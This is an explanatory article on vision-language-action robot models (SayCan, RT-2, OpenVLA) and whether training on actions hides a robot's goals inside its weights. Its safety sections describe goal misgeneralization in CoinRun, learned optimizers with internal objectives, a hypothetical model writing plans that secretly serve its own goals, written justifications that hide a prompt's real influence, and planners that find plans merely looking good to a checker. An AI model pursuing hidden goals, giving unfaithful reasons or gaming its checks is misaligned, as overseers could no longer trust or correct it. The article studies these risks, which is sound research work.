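# Vision-language-action models: planning and control in one fine-tuned network

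## Robots directed by a prompted language model

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs the movements of a robot. Engineers make one by taking a language model that already handles pictures and training it further on recordings of robots at work. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) named this class of model in *RT-2*.

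In earlier robots that took requests in plain language, a language model wrote out the steps of a plan, and separate networks or hand-written programs carried out each step. Because a bystander can read the plan in such a modular system before the robot moves, some authors have argued that the goals of these agents are in readable text rather than in a trained network. A VLA casts doubt on that argument because it turns instructions into movements inside the network, where nobody can read the process directly. How much doubt it casts depends on how the two designs work.

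### Some machine-learning background

A *policy* is the function that turns what a robot observes into its next action. The observation usually includes camera images and the positions of the robot's own joints; *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, treats a description of the task as optional. In most recent robots the policy is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on its *weights*. These are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while the robot runs. After training, the robot's behavior changes only because its input has changed or because the network chooses its output partly at random.

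A language model is a network that continues text. It works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a sentence, a program repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A program can also score an existing sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, which gives the model's probability for the whole sentence. The prompt is the text that a user or programmer gives the model to continue. It can change the model's output a great deal, but it doesn't change the weights.

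A *vision-language model* (VLM) accepts images and text and answers in text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card (a maker's fact sheet) for a current VLM for robots, lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and text as the only output. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the card for a VLA from the same day, lists robot actions in the form of numbers as the output. A VLM becomes a VLA through *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished network on a smaller and more specific body of data. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, but developers hope the network will keep most of what it learned from web text and pictures while it learns the new job.

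For robots, the new data are mostly demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. *Imitation training* then adjusts the weights until the network, given a recorded image, outputs roughly the movement the person made. (Robotics papers call the plainest version behavior cloning.) Such data are slow to collect. The demonstrations used to train RT-2, each labeled with a short instruction, took 13 robots 17 months to record in an office kitchen. The data also contain no examples of when a robot should wait, as Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, because every input is paired with an action and some teams even delete the moments in which the robot stands still.

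*Outcome training*, a form of reinforcement learning, needs no demonstrated answer. The network attempts the task and receives a reward if it succeeds, and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded behavior more likely. Many methods also train a *value function*, which estimates the expected future reward from the robot's current situation. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the chance of success is p, the expected reward is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. The value function for such a task therefore estimates the chance that the robot will succeed from its current situation.

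### SayCan, step by step

A language model given the request "I spilled my drink, can you help?" may well suggest using a vacuum cleaner. The suggestion is reasonable, but it does not help a robot that has no vacuum cleaner or cannot operate one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. Their system, SayCan, lets the language model choose only among actions the robot can perform.

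The robot was a mobile base with one arm. It had a fixed list of skills, each with a short name ("find a sponge"), a policy that performed it and a value function that estimated its chance of success. Ahn and colleagues drew up 551 skills involving 17 objects and used the more reliable and more easily combined ones in their tests. Policies trained by imitation succeeded more often at that stage, so reinforcement learning mainly supplied the value functions. The planner was PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. The team did not train it for the robot, but set the format of its plans with a prompt containing a few examples.

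A request then goes through the following loop:

1. The request enters the prompt, after the example plans.
2. For every skill on the list, the language model computes the probability that the skill's name is the next line of the plan.
3. For every skill, the value function estimates from the present camera image how likely the skill is to succeed now.
4. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and selects the skill with the largest product.
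5. That skill's policy moves the robot. SayCan adds the skill's name to the plan in the prompt and goes back to step 2, until the winning entry is "done".

In symbols, with *i* for the request, *h* for the steps already in the plan, *s* for the present scene, $\ell_k$ for the name of skill *k* and $c_k$ for its successful completion, the choice is

$$k^{*} = \arg\max_{k} \; p(\ell_k \mid i, h) \times p(c_k \mid s, \ell_k)$$

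Ahn and colleagues justify the multiplication by assuming that a skill that fails makes no progress on the request, and that a skill that succeeds makes progress with the probability the language model assigns to it. The product is then proportional to the chance that the skill makes progress on the request.

In an example with invented numbers, the list contains both "find a sponge" and "pick up the vacuum cleaner", and no vacuum cleaner is in view. The language model gives the sponge 0.30 and the vacuum cleaner 0.40, so its scores alone would select the vacuum cleaner. The value function gives the sponge 0.80 and the vacuum cleaner 0.05. The products are 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 and 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, so the robot starts looking for a sponge. That step is then in the prompt on the next pass, which raises the language model's score for picking the sponge up. In response to a spill, the real system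 found a sponge, picked it up, brought it to the person and ended with "done".

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 requests. Each plan and each performance needed approval from at least two of three judges to count as a success. In the mock kitchen where the robot's skills were trained, 84% of the plans were right and the robot carried out 74% of the requests. In a real office kitchen, the planning success rate fell only slightly, to 81%, but the execution success rate fell to 60%.

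These numbers are out of date as a measure of what robots can do, but the failures are still instructive because the modular design lets an engineer tell which part went wrong. Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the value functions. This split presumably covers only wrong choices of skill, since it has no category for a fumbled grasp. On the longest requests, most failures came from the language model choosing "done" too early, for instance after the robot had brought one object of two. When the team added skills for opening and closing drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot carried out only 33% of them. The modular design also let the team switch to a different language model, FLAN, and keep the same skills, though planning success fell to 70% and execution success to 61%.

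Without the value functions, the share of correct plans dropped from 84% to 67%. In the same 2022 kitchen experiments, Ahn and colleagues also gave each full request directly to an imitation-trained policy, with no language model to break it into steps. The robot completed none of the 101 requests.

SayCan had no good way to detect that a step had failed. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by adding success detectors' results, scene descriptions and people's replies to the language model's prompt. The model's weights were still frozen, but it could use this feedback to retry the step or make a new plan. In a simulated test with deliberate disturbances, the robot succeeded at sorting blocks into bowls of the same color 56% of the time when the prompt held only a list of objects and 82% when it also held a running account of progress.

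*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the fixed list of steps with short Python programs that a prompted code-writing model produces. The programs call perception and movement functions. For example, a loop can drive the robot to the right until a detector finds an apple. A request to move a can "a bit to the right" doesn't need a separate skill, because the program can read the gripper's position and add ten centimeters to one coordinate.

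All three systems record in words or code what the robot is supposed to do next. However, Xu, Li and Ye (2026) note in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* that SayCan and Inner Monologue depend on externally defined skills. Even a perfect plan is of little use if none of the listed skills can carry it out.

### Where the parts sit

| Part | Modular system | VLA |
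|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Text in the language model's prompt | Text in the network's input, next to the camera image |
| Plan | Skill names or program code, outside the weights | Often no separate plan; some VLAs write out steps before they move |
| Motor skill | Separate policies or control functions | The fine-tuned network itself, sometimes with an added part for movement |
| Decision to stop | The planner's "done" or the end of the program; SayCan's skills also have their own "terminate" action | An output of the network in RT-2; in many others a step limit or an outside monitor |

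The last row is less clear-cut than the others. RT-2 has a special output for ending an episode, which it is supposed to produce when it has succeeded, but many later VLAs have nothing as reliable. *From Knowing to Doing Precisely* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes models that finish a task and keep moving until they reach a preset number of steps, at which point the test records a failure. It adds a component outside the network that compares the current camera image with stored images of finished tasks. On one set of simulated tasks, this alone raised the success rate of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, from 83.2% to 85.6%. *ReViP* (2026) defines "completion" for the VLAs it covers as the point where the robot's actions stop changing much, and makes clear that the model does not decide this. *Echo* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead has the VLA output two extra numbers with every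 batch of movements, one for "stop" and one for "failure". A high stop value with a low failure value means success, and two high values mean that the robot should give up. A VLA without such an output may still encode internally that the task is over, but its training has given it no reliable way to act on that information.

SayCan, Inner Monologue and Code as Policies all appeared between April and September 2022. By July 2023, Brohan and colleagues were describing such language-model planners as a "state machine" on top of controllers that gained nothing from web-scale training. With RT-2, they trained the vision-language model (VLM) to output the movements itself. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) lists OpenVLA and π0, both from 2024, as products of the same approach, fine-tuning a VLM on large collections of robot recordings. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*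 (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found at the end of 2025 that nearly all leading VLAs were built on a pretrained VLM. The older division between planning and control continues in Gemini Robotics 2, which pairs a VLA for movement with a separate reasoning model that plans the steps and tracks progress. Parada (2026) announced it on July 30, 2026, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*.

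## The argument that training on actions puts goals back into the weights

The argument that modular systems are safer comes mainly from philosophers and AI safety researchers. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) makes this argument for language agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly and keep the agent's goals, beliefs and plans in files of ordinary sentences. The paper's main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each character has a written backstory and a language model drafts the character's plan for the day. A set of university course slides, *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, lists SayCan as a language agent in robotics. SayCan fits the description fairly well, since both its request and its plan are text.

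Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also put numbers on the benefit. They start from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of catastrophe if people build artificial general intelligence and lose control of it. The estimate multiplies four probabilities: 0.4 that safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones, 0.65 that some systems then meet inputs that lead them to seek power, 0.4 that this goes as far as permanently disempowering humanity, and 0.95 that the result counts as an existential catastrophe. The product is about 10%. To allow for language agents, they cut each 0.4 to 0.04 and halve the 0.65:

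$$0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.04 \times 0.95 \approx 0.0005$$

That is 0.05%. With milder reductions they get 1.9%, and they offer both figures only as illustrations. The reductions also reflect their expectation that developers will choose to build language agents. A robot whose network goes straight from instruction to movement isn't a language agent, and they warn about this case in particular. They think the future would be much less safe with advanced successors of Gato, a 2022 network trained on text, images and games, "directly manipulating objects in the physical world without specifying their plans in natural language".

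### Five reassurances

The literature on language agents suggests five reasons to worry less about a modular system, some explicit in the sources and others inferred.

1. *The goal is text that people can read and change.* This is explicit. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe goals such as organizing a Valentine's Day party, and they would add limits such as "Do not harm humans" in the same form.
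2. *The plan is written before it is executed.* This is explicit too. Each action appears in words, as part of a plan that somebody can evaluate.
3. *No reward for results has shaped the planner's aims.* Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say only that the agent's objective is a sentence and not a reward function, which is a point about how users set tasks. The claim about training is explicit in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024), a blog post arguing that a model trained to predict text has no reason to plan ahead or deceive strategically, and that rewards for final results would encourage both. The post makes an exception for training on human ratings of answers, because this adds little capability.
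4. *Checks can sit between planner and skills.* Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that GPT-4 could grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and that a failed grade could stop the agent automatically. They also suggest acting only when, for example, ten copies of the language model recommend the same plan. Putting such a check in front of a robot's motor skills is an inference, though an easy one.
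5. *The planner keeps the language model's common sense and restraint.* Only the common sense is explicit. In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over. A language agent with the request in English wouldn't do this, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue, because GPT-4 can tell that flipping is not stacking. That the planner would also keep a chatbot's habit of refusing harmful requests is an inference. They themselves mention an early OpenAI model, InstructGPT, that explained how to steal without getting caught.

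The reassurance about rewards has weakened the most. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it had trained its reasoning model o1 with reinforcement learning, so the reassurance would not apply to a planner built on a similar model.

Readable goals also have a drawback, because people with bad intentions can change them too. The philosopher Inchul Yum accepted in 2024 that language agents are easier to align, but objected that this makes them easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini replied in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that better AI would bring many of the harms Yum listed in any case, and that the list left out the catastrophe language agents are supposed to prevent. Neither of them doubts that the goal is readable.

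### The counterargument in steps

VLAs are close to the successors of Gato in the warning. Together with research on what trained agents learn to pursue, the warning leads to the following argument:

1. Training on actions changes the weights that interpret the goal. SayCan's planner kept the weights it had as a language model, but a VLM that becomes a VLA usually does not.
2. This training compares the network's movements with a demonstrator's, or rewards a finished task. It doesn't check separately whether the network has understood the instruction.
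3. In the training data, the stated goal goes together with other things, such as a particular kitchen, a familiar object or the place where that object usually stands.
4. A network can therefore do well in training by responding to those other things.
5. After training, the stated goal and its usual surroundings can come apart. The robot may then move as skillfully as before, toward the wrong outcome.
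6. So the goal pursued may differ from the goal stated, even though the instruction is still there in plain text.

The conclusion is only that this may happen. The claims about training are true of most VLAs, although developers can freeze part of the network. How closely goals correlate with surroundings depends on the data set. The claim that most needs evidence is that networks learn the surroundings instead of the goal and remain competent when the surroundings no longer match the goal.

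Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered a related worry about language agents, that a future model, "GPT-10", might develop goals of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. They thought this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, its weights don't change while the agent runs, and any long-term scheme would have to pass through a memory file that people can read. A VLA's weights don't change during operation either, but the other two reasons apply poorly to it. Action training pairs the network's outputs with a robot's movements, so it provides a lot of information about what those outputs do. And people can't check a list of joint positions for a hidden purpose as they could a sentence.

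### What "in the weights" can mean

The claim that a robot's goals are in its weights can mean at least three things, some much more alarming than others.

| Sense | Meaning | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| General competence | The trained ability to pursue whichever goal is named | In the same scene, a different instruction leads to a different outcome, and the robot still gets there when someone moves the object |
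| Trained default | What the network does when the instruction is missing or conflicts with habit | With an empty instruction (a null prompt), the robot carries out a familiar task; with a request for the less familiar of two objects, it fetches the familiar one |
| Standing aim | An outcome the network pursues across tasks, whatever it is told | Under unrelated instructions and in different scenes, the robot keeps bringing about the same outcome, finds another way when blocked and neglects its assigned task to do so |

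When training gives a model general competence, the text instruction still sets the goal. The model may no longer write a plan that people can conveniently check, but changing the instruction still changes what the robot does. But if training also instills a default behavior, the instruction is no longer a reliable guide to what the robot will do, which may be a nuisance or a hazard depending on the behavior.

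A standing aim would be the most worrying and the hardest to demonstrate. A robot that makes the same movement after every instruction might just be repeating a habit, so an experimenter would have to block the usual route and see whether the robot reaches the same outcome another way.

### CoinRun: the right skills and the wrong goal

The evidence that agents can be competent and still pursue the wrong goal comes from video games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next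 to a wall. For the test, the team put it in random accessible places.

The trained agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that an agent in new circumstances keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. The reward was correct, but on every training level the agent earned exactly the same by going right as by reaching the coin. Training on that reward therefore favored neither goal, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

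The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent could have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right. To test this, the team made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so its policy was to go right. The value function, which had learned from the same rewards in the same training run, favored walls instead. Its estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it.

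Other games gave similar results. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze was later given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests but received rewards only for the chests. After training where keys were scarce, it kept collecting keys in levels that had twice as many keys as chests. A cue can mislead an agent even if it doesn't predict the reward perfectly. In a maze where cheese was usually near the upper right corner, the agent relied on location until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

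More varied training helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train on levels with moved coins, without any information about rewards in those levels.

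It is not always obvious whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or has just lost its skills, so Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test. It asks which of two explanations makes the agent's recorded path, τ, more likely: an agent pursuing some reward *R*, or a "device" *d*, meaning a fixed policy with no goal. Each explanation covers many candidates, which the test weights by their prior plausibility, η:

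$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of more than 0.99 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was an agent. For a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was 0.07. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with prior probabilities and quickly becomes unmanageable in complex settings, so a robotics team would have to use behavioral tests like those in the table instead.

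The CoinRun agent had only one task and no instructions, so its behavior would look the same whether it had a trained default or a standing aim. The experiment shows that training can put a goal the designers didn't choose into the weights, but not that the goal would persist if the task changed.

### Learned optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already described a more demanding way for a network to have a goal. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, because it searches for weights that score well. *Learned optimization*, or mesa-optimization, occurs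 when the trained network is also an optimizer. Its internal objective may then differ from the training objective.

Their example is a maze in which the network is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. A network that searched for routes to red things would do well in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it would still navigate skillfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

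Goal misgeneralization doesn't require such a search, and Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate one. Simple habits could also take an agent to the right. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its behavior, so a video of a robot at work can't establish whether the robot is an optimizer. If a robot kept reaching the same outcome by new routes in unfamiliar scenes, that would be some indirect evidence of search.

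### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the planner was always a trained network, so the goals never left the weights. SayCan's request was text, but the weights of its language model, PaLM, determined how the system interpreted it. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language agents in general inherit the problems of the model inside them, including hallucinations, misalignment and unpredictability, and that adding memory and tools doesn't fix these problems.

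Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that nobody can read the processes inside the language model. They compare these processes to a person's neurons, since we can understand someone's reasons without understanding their brain. The comparison works only if the agent's written reasons are its real ones. In a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, a hint in the prompt swayed the answers of two language models, whose written justifications never mentioned it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not very worried, because they thought language agents wouldn't receive such prompts and because they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. These two reasons are rather weak support for a claim about language agents in general.

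The objection makes the difference between the two designs smaller, but they still differ in when a mistake becomes visible. If PaLM misinterprets a request, the wrong skill name appears in the plan before the arm moves, whereas the first sign of a VLA's mistake may be the movement itself.

Researchers also disagree about whether planners will stay readable. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called agents built from language models "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems", because their parts solve tasks that people can understand and exchange results that people can read. Oliver Habryka replied that developers would train whole agents end to end in complicated environments, and that planning would move inside the network. Christiano expected such training to make at most a marginal difference.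 Developers did turn to end-to-end training for robot movement, but mostly with imitation rather than the reinforcement learning Habryka had in mind. Another commenter warned that if developers set a planner up to get as many plans as possible past an automatic checking model, it may find plans that merely look good to the checker.

A better objection is that most VLAs learn mainly by copying people, whereas the CoinRun agent learned from rewards, and copying does not obviously select for goals. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept its extinction, so a network that took control and accepted extinction would be imitating humans very poorly. (A commenter objected that nobody has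 taken control because nobody has been able to, so this history reveals little about what people would do if they could.) Cohen and Hutter also reject six opposing arguments, including one from Hubinger and colleagues.

This is a reason to doubt that imitation produces a dangerous standing aim. It has little bearing on trained defaults, such as fetching the familiar cup instead of the requested one, because they pose no existential threat. Langosco and colleagues note that networks trained on labeled examples also rely on misleading cues, but that in such cases it is hard to tell a changed goal from a lost skill. The same ambiguity will often affect robots trained by imitation, because a robot that grasps the wrong cup may have failed to recognize the right one. Some VLAs are now also trained on outcomes, which makes them more like the CoinRun agent.

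Copying purposeful behavior may also require the network to represent the purpose. A network can learn a single path if the cup is in the same place in every demonstration, but if the cup's position varies, the network has to locate the cup and guide the arm toward it. If the demonstrators sometimes fumble and try again, it also helps to keep track of what they were trying to do. The varied demonstrations that make a robot competent therefore probably also encourage some internal representation of the goal. The CoinRun results with moved coins suggest the same thing, though those agents were trained with rewards.

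However, a system can represent a goal without having it. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin accepts that the Smallville characters are agents and represent their goals, but denies that this amounts to desire. He gives the example of a man who is disposed to turn on radios but sees nothing good in doing so. Butlin also considers it an open empirical question whether language models, while learning to predict text, have learned to respond to a stated goal with outputs that serve it. The same question arises for VLAs, with movements in place of text.

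A VLA does have one thing the CoinRun agent lacked, which is an instruction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that you can simply tell a language agent whether color or shape matters, even if the two have always gone together in its experience. You can tell a VLA too, but this helps only if the network uses what you tell it. Suppose that each scene *s* in the training data comes with only one instruction *i*. For example, whenever there is a sponge on the counter, the instruction is to wipe the counter. The instruction then adds nothing to a prediction of the demonstrator's action *a*, and for every training example

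$$p(a \mid s, i) = p(a \mid s)$$

A network that ignores the instruction can match these demonstrations as well as one that uses it. The VLM's earlier training on language may make it more likely to use the instruction, but nothing in the robot data favors doing so. If the demonstrators do different things in the same scene depending on the instruction, the equation fails and ignoring the instruction leads to errors. In CoinRun, changing 2% of the levels made a large difference, so a modest number of such scenes might be enough for a robot. Researchers have begun to test how well VLAs use their instructions by giving the models empty or conflicting ones.

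## How movements become text that a language model outputs

Brohan and colleagues built RT-2 from existing vision-language models, making few changes and adding no layers for movement. They wrote each recorded movement as a short string of numbers and trained the network to output that string in answer to the question "what action should the robot take to [instruction]?" A program outside the network converts the numbers into motor commands. After the robot moves a little, the camera takes a new picture and the network answers the same question again.

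Later VLAs have replaced many details of this method, but most still learn by imitating a demonstrator, which affects what kind of goal a VLA can acquire.

### From a movement to a string of numbers

The conversion has four steps:

1. A program describes each recorded movement with eight numbers. Three give the displacement of the gripper along the x, y and z axes, three give its rotation, one gives how far the gripper is open, and one is a stop signal for the end of the task.
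2. For each number except the stop signal, the program divides the range of possible values into 256 equal bins and replaces the value with the number of its bin, from 0 to 255.
3. Each bin number receives a token from the language model's vocabulary. PaLI-X, one of the two VLMs behind RT-2, already had a separate token for every integer up to 1000, so bin 161 simply became the token "161". The other, PaLM-E, had no such tokens, so the team took the 256 least-used tokens in its vocabulary and gave them new meanings.
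4. The program writes the eight tokens in a fixed order with spaces between them.

These symbols are called *action tokens*, and each stands for a small range of a movement value. Suppose that displacements along one axis run from −0.05 to 0.05 meters (an invented range) and that the demonstrator moved the gripper by 0.013 meters. The bin is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{0.013 - (-0.05)}{0.10} \times 256 \right\rfloor = \lfloor 161.28 \rfloor = 161$$

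To convert the token back, the program takes the middle of the bin:

$$-0.05 + \frac{161 + 0.5}{256} \times 0.10 \approx 0.0131 \text{ m}$$

The robot therefore moves about 0.09 millimeters too far. With this range, rounding can never cause an error of more than about 0.2 millimeters.

Brohan and colleagues give "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255" as one example of an output string. Someone who knows the format can work out roughly which way the gripper is about to move. For example, if the ranges are centered on zero, the 128 means almost no movement along the x axis. But the string doesn't show which object the robot is reaching for, or why.

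When the request is a robot task, the program considers only valid action tokens, because the motors can't use ordinary words. It allows the full vocabulary for ordinary questions about pictures. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) describes a more elaborate version for a model that writes movements with ordinary number tokens. At every position, grammar rules determine which tokens would keep the string well formed. The program sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.

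This restriction controls only the format of the output, and the network chooses the movement. A valid string of action tokens can still send the arm to the wrong cup, and a person can tell little from reading it, unlike an entry on SayCan's list of skills.

### The training loss

For a camera image *s*, an instruction *i* and the demonstrator's action tokens $a_1$ to $a_8$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{8} \log p(a_k \mid s, i, a_1, \ldots, a_{k-1})$$

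Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. If the network gives each of the demonstrator's eight tokens a probability of 0.5, the loss is 8 × 0.693, or about 5.5. At 0.9 for each token, it is about 0.84, and it reaches zero only when all eight have a probability of 1. Language models use the same loss to learn to continue text, and Brohan and colleagues point out that using it in robotics amounts to behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation training.

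The formula contains no term for what happened to the cup or for how close a wrong token's movement is to the demonstrated one. If the demonstrator's token was 161, the loss depends only on the probability the network gave to 161. The loss is the same whether the network put the rest of its probability on 162, which is almost the same movement, or on 10, which is a large movement in the opposite direction. The network has to learn from many examples that neighboring bins produce similar movements.

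Fine-tuning a VLM only on robot recordings can damage what it learned from the web. Brohan and colleagues therefore kept training the VLM on its original data alongside the robot data, a method they call co-fine-tuning. Robot data made up about half of the mix for the PaLI-X version and about two thirds for the PaLM-E version. Most of the rest came from a collection of about ten billion pictures with text in 109 languages, which its makers had filtered down to one billion.

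### RT-2's results

Brohan and colleagues built PaLI-X versions with 5 billion and 55 billion weights and a PaLM-E version with 12 billion. They ran about 6,000 trials in all. The largest model was too big for a computer on the robot, so it ran in a data center and sent one to three movement commands per second over the network. They mainly compared these models with RT-1, a predecessor with 35 million weights that learned from the same robot data but did not start from a pretrained VLM.

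| Success rate (%) | RT-1 | RT-2, PaLI-X (55 billion) | RT-2, PaLM-E (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the training data | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| Unseen objects, easy | 31 | 70 | 84 |
| Unseen objects, hard | 43 | 62 | 76 |
| All unseen objects, backgrounds and environments | 32 | 62 | 62 |
| Instructions with symbols | 16 | 82 | 36 |
| Instructions that need reasoning | 16 | 46 | 43 |
| Instructions about people in photographs | 20 | 53 | 43 |

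The pretrained VLM made no difference on familiar tasks, but it helped with unfamiliar objects and with instructions such as "push coke can on top of heart", which had no counterpart in the robot data. A small caveat to the PaLM-E result is that the model's earlier training included robot images for planning tasks, some similar to the test scenes, though those examples contained no movements.

One of the reasoning instructions was "move banana near the sum of two plus one". To obey it, the network has to arrive at three, find the three on the table and steer toward it, all before it outputs the first number. The two versions succeeded on only 25% and 35% of the arithmetic instructions. (The smaller PaLM-E version was the better one, which Brohan and colleagues attribute to the data in its original training.)

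They also tested how much pretraining and joint training on web and robot data contributed, using unseen objects, backgrounds and environments. A 5-billion-weight network trained from scratch succeeded 9% of the time. Starting from the pretrained VLM and fine-tuning on robot data alone raised this to 42%, and joint training raised it to 44%. Joint training helped the 55-billion-weight model more, raising success from 52% to 63%. The evidence for pretraining is much stronger than the evidence for joint training. In the smaller model, joint training lowered success against unfamiliar backgrounds, from 79% to 67% in the easy cases and from 50% to 29% in the hard ones.

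More recent work supports joint training in a different design. In *VLAFlow*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training on about 5,000 hours of robot data, with the same network structure throughout. Training on actions alone worked poorly on data from many different sources, while adding language training helped preserve the model's ability to generalize across pictures and words.

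RT-2 did not learn any new movements from web data. Brohan and colleagues found that it could apply the skills from the demonstrations to new objects and places, but it performed poorly at folding towels, wiping with them or grasping objects by their handles. In a tabletop pushing task, a version of RT-2 followed the instruction to the correct object, a pen, but it had not learned how a pen behaves when pushed and let it roll off the table.

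Brohan and colleagues also fine-tuned the PaLM-E version for a few hundred more steps on examples with a short written plan before the action tokens. Given "I'm hungry", this model wrote that it would pick up a chocolate bar, then produced the eight numbers. They showed examples of this but did not measure a success rate. Later VLAs use written reasoning much more.

### One network for seeing, reading and moving

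RT-2 uses one set of weights to judge the scene, interpret the request and move the arm, whereas SayCan used separate parts. Training on an error in a predicted movement can therefore change how the network processes the picture or the instruction, as well as how it controls the gripper. Because RT-2 does not choose a skill that people can inspect, finding out whether it misinterpreted the instruction or misjudged the scene requires designing a test or studying the inside of the network.

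The merged network does not make long plans. Each string covers a fraction of a second, and each recorded instruction names one skill and one or two objects. Brohan and colleagues list extended reasoning among RT-2's weaknesses. OpenVLA, its best-known open-source successor, receives only the current image, so after it puts one of two cups into a cupboard and closes the door, it has no record of having done so. For a request such as cleaning up after a spilled drink, a person or another program must still divide the work into steps.

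A network without such a record also cannot store a goal between movements. Any goal that lasts longer than one movement has to come from the instruction, the visible scene or the weights each time the network runs. The instruction can provide the goal for a short task, because the program supplies it again with every image.

### OpenVLA

RT-2's weights were not available to outside researchers. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a model whose weights and training code are public, which made it a common starting point for experiments. The model has about 7 billion weights and starts from Prismatic, a VLM that combines the language model Llama 2 with two image-processing networks. Its developers trained it on 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of recordings from many laboratories and types of robot.

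OpenVLA keeps the 256 bins but has them cover only the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded values. RT-2's bins ran from the smallest recorded value to the largest, so a few outliers could make every bin wider. In the invented example above, one displacement of 0.5 meters in each direction would widen the range tenfold and increase the bin width from 0.39 to 3.9 millimeters. Llama's vocabulary had only 100 spare tokens, so OpenVLA's developers overwrote the 256 least-used ones.

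OpenVLA outputs seven tokens per movement, three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper, and omits the stop signal that RT-2 used. The loss covers only these action tokens, and the training data contain no web images, which would help preserve the VLM's other abilities. Language models usually go through their training data once or twice, but OpenVLA went through its robot data 27 times because its performance on real robots kept improving until it predicted more than 95% of the training tokens correctly.

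OpenVLA's developers compared it with RT-2-X, a 55-billion-weight version of RT-2 trained on data from many robots. In 170 trials per model on a small WidowX arm, OpenVLA succeeded 70.6% of the time and RT-2-X 50.6%. In 60 trials per model on the robot used for the original RT-2 experiments, the rates were 85.0% and 78.3%, a difference within the margin of error. OpenVLA has about an eighth as many weights as RT-2-X but was trained on nearly three times as many demonstrations.

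RT-2-X did better than OpenVLA on tasks with unfamiliar objects and concepts. *OpenVLA* attributes this to RT-2-X's larger-scale web training and its joint training on web and robot data. That is plausible, but RT-2-X led by only one point, scoring 15.5 out of 40 to OpenVLA's 14.5, with partial successes counted as half.

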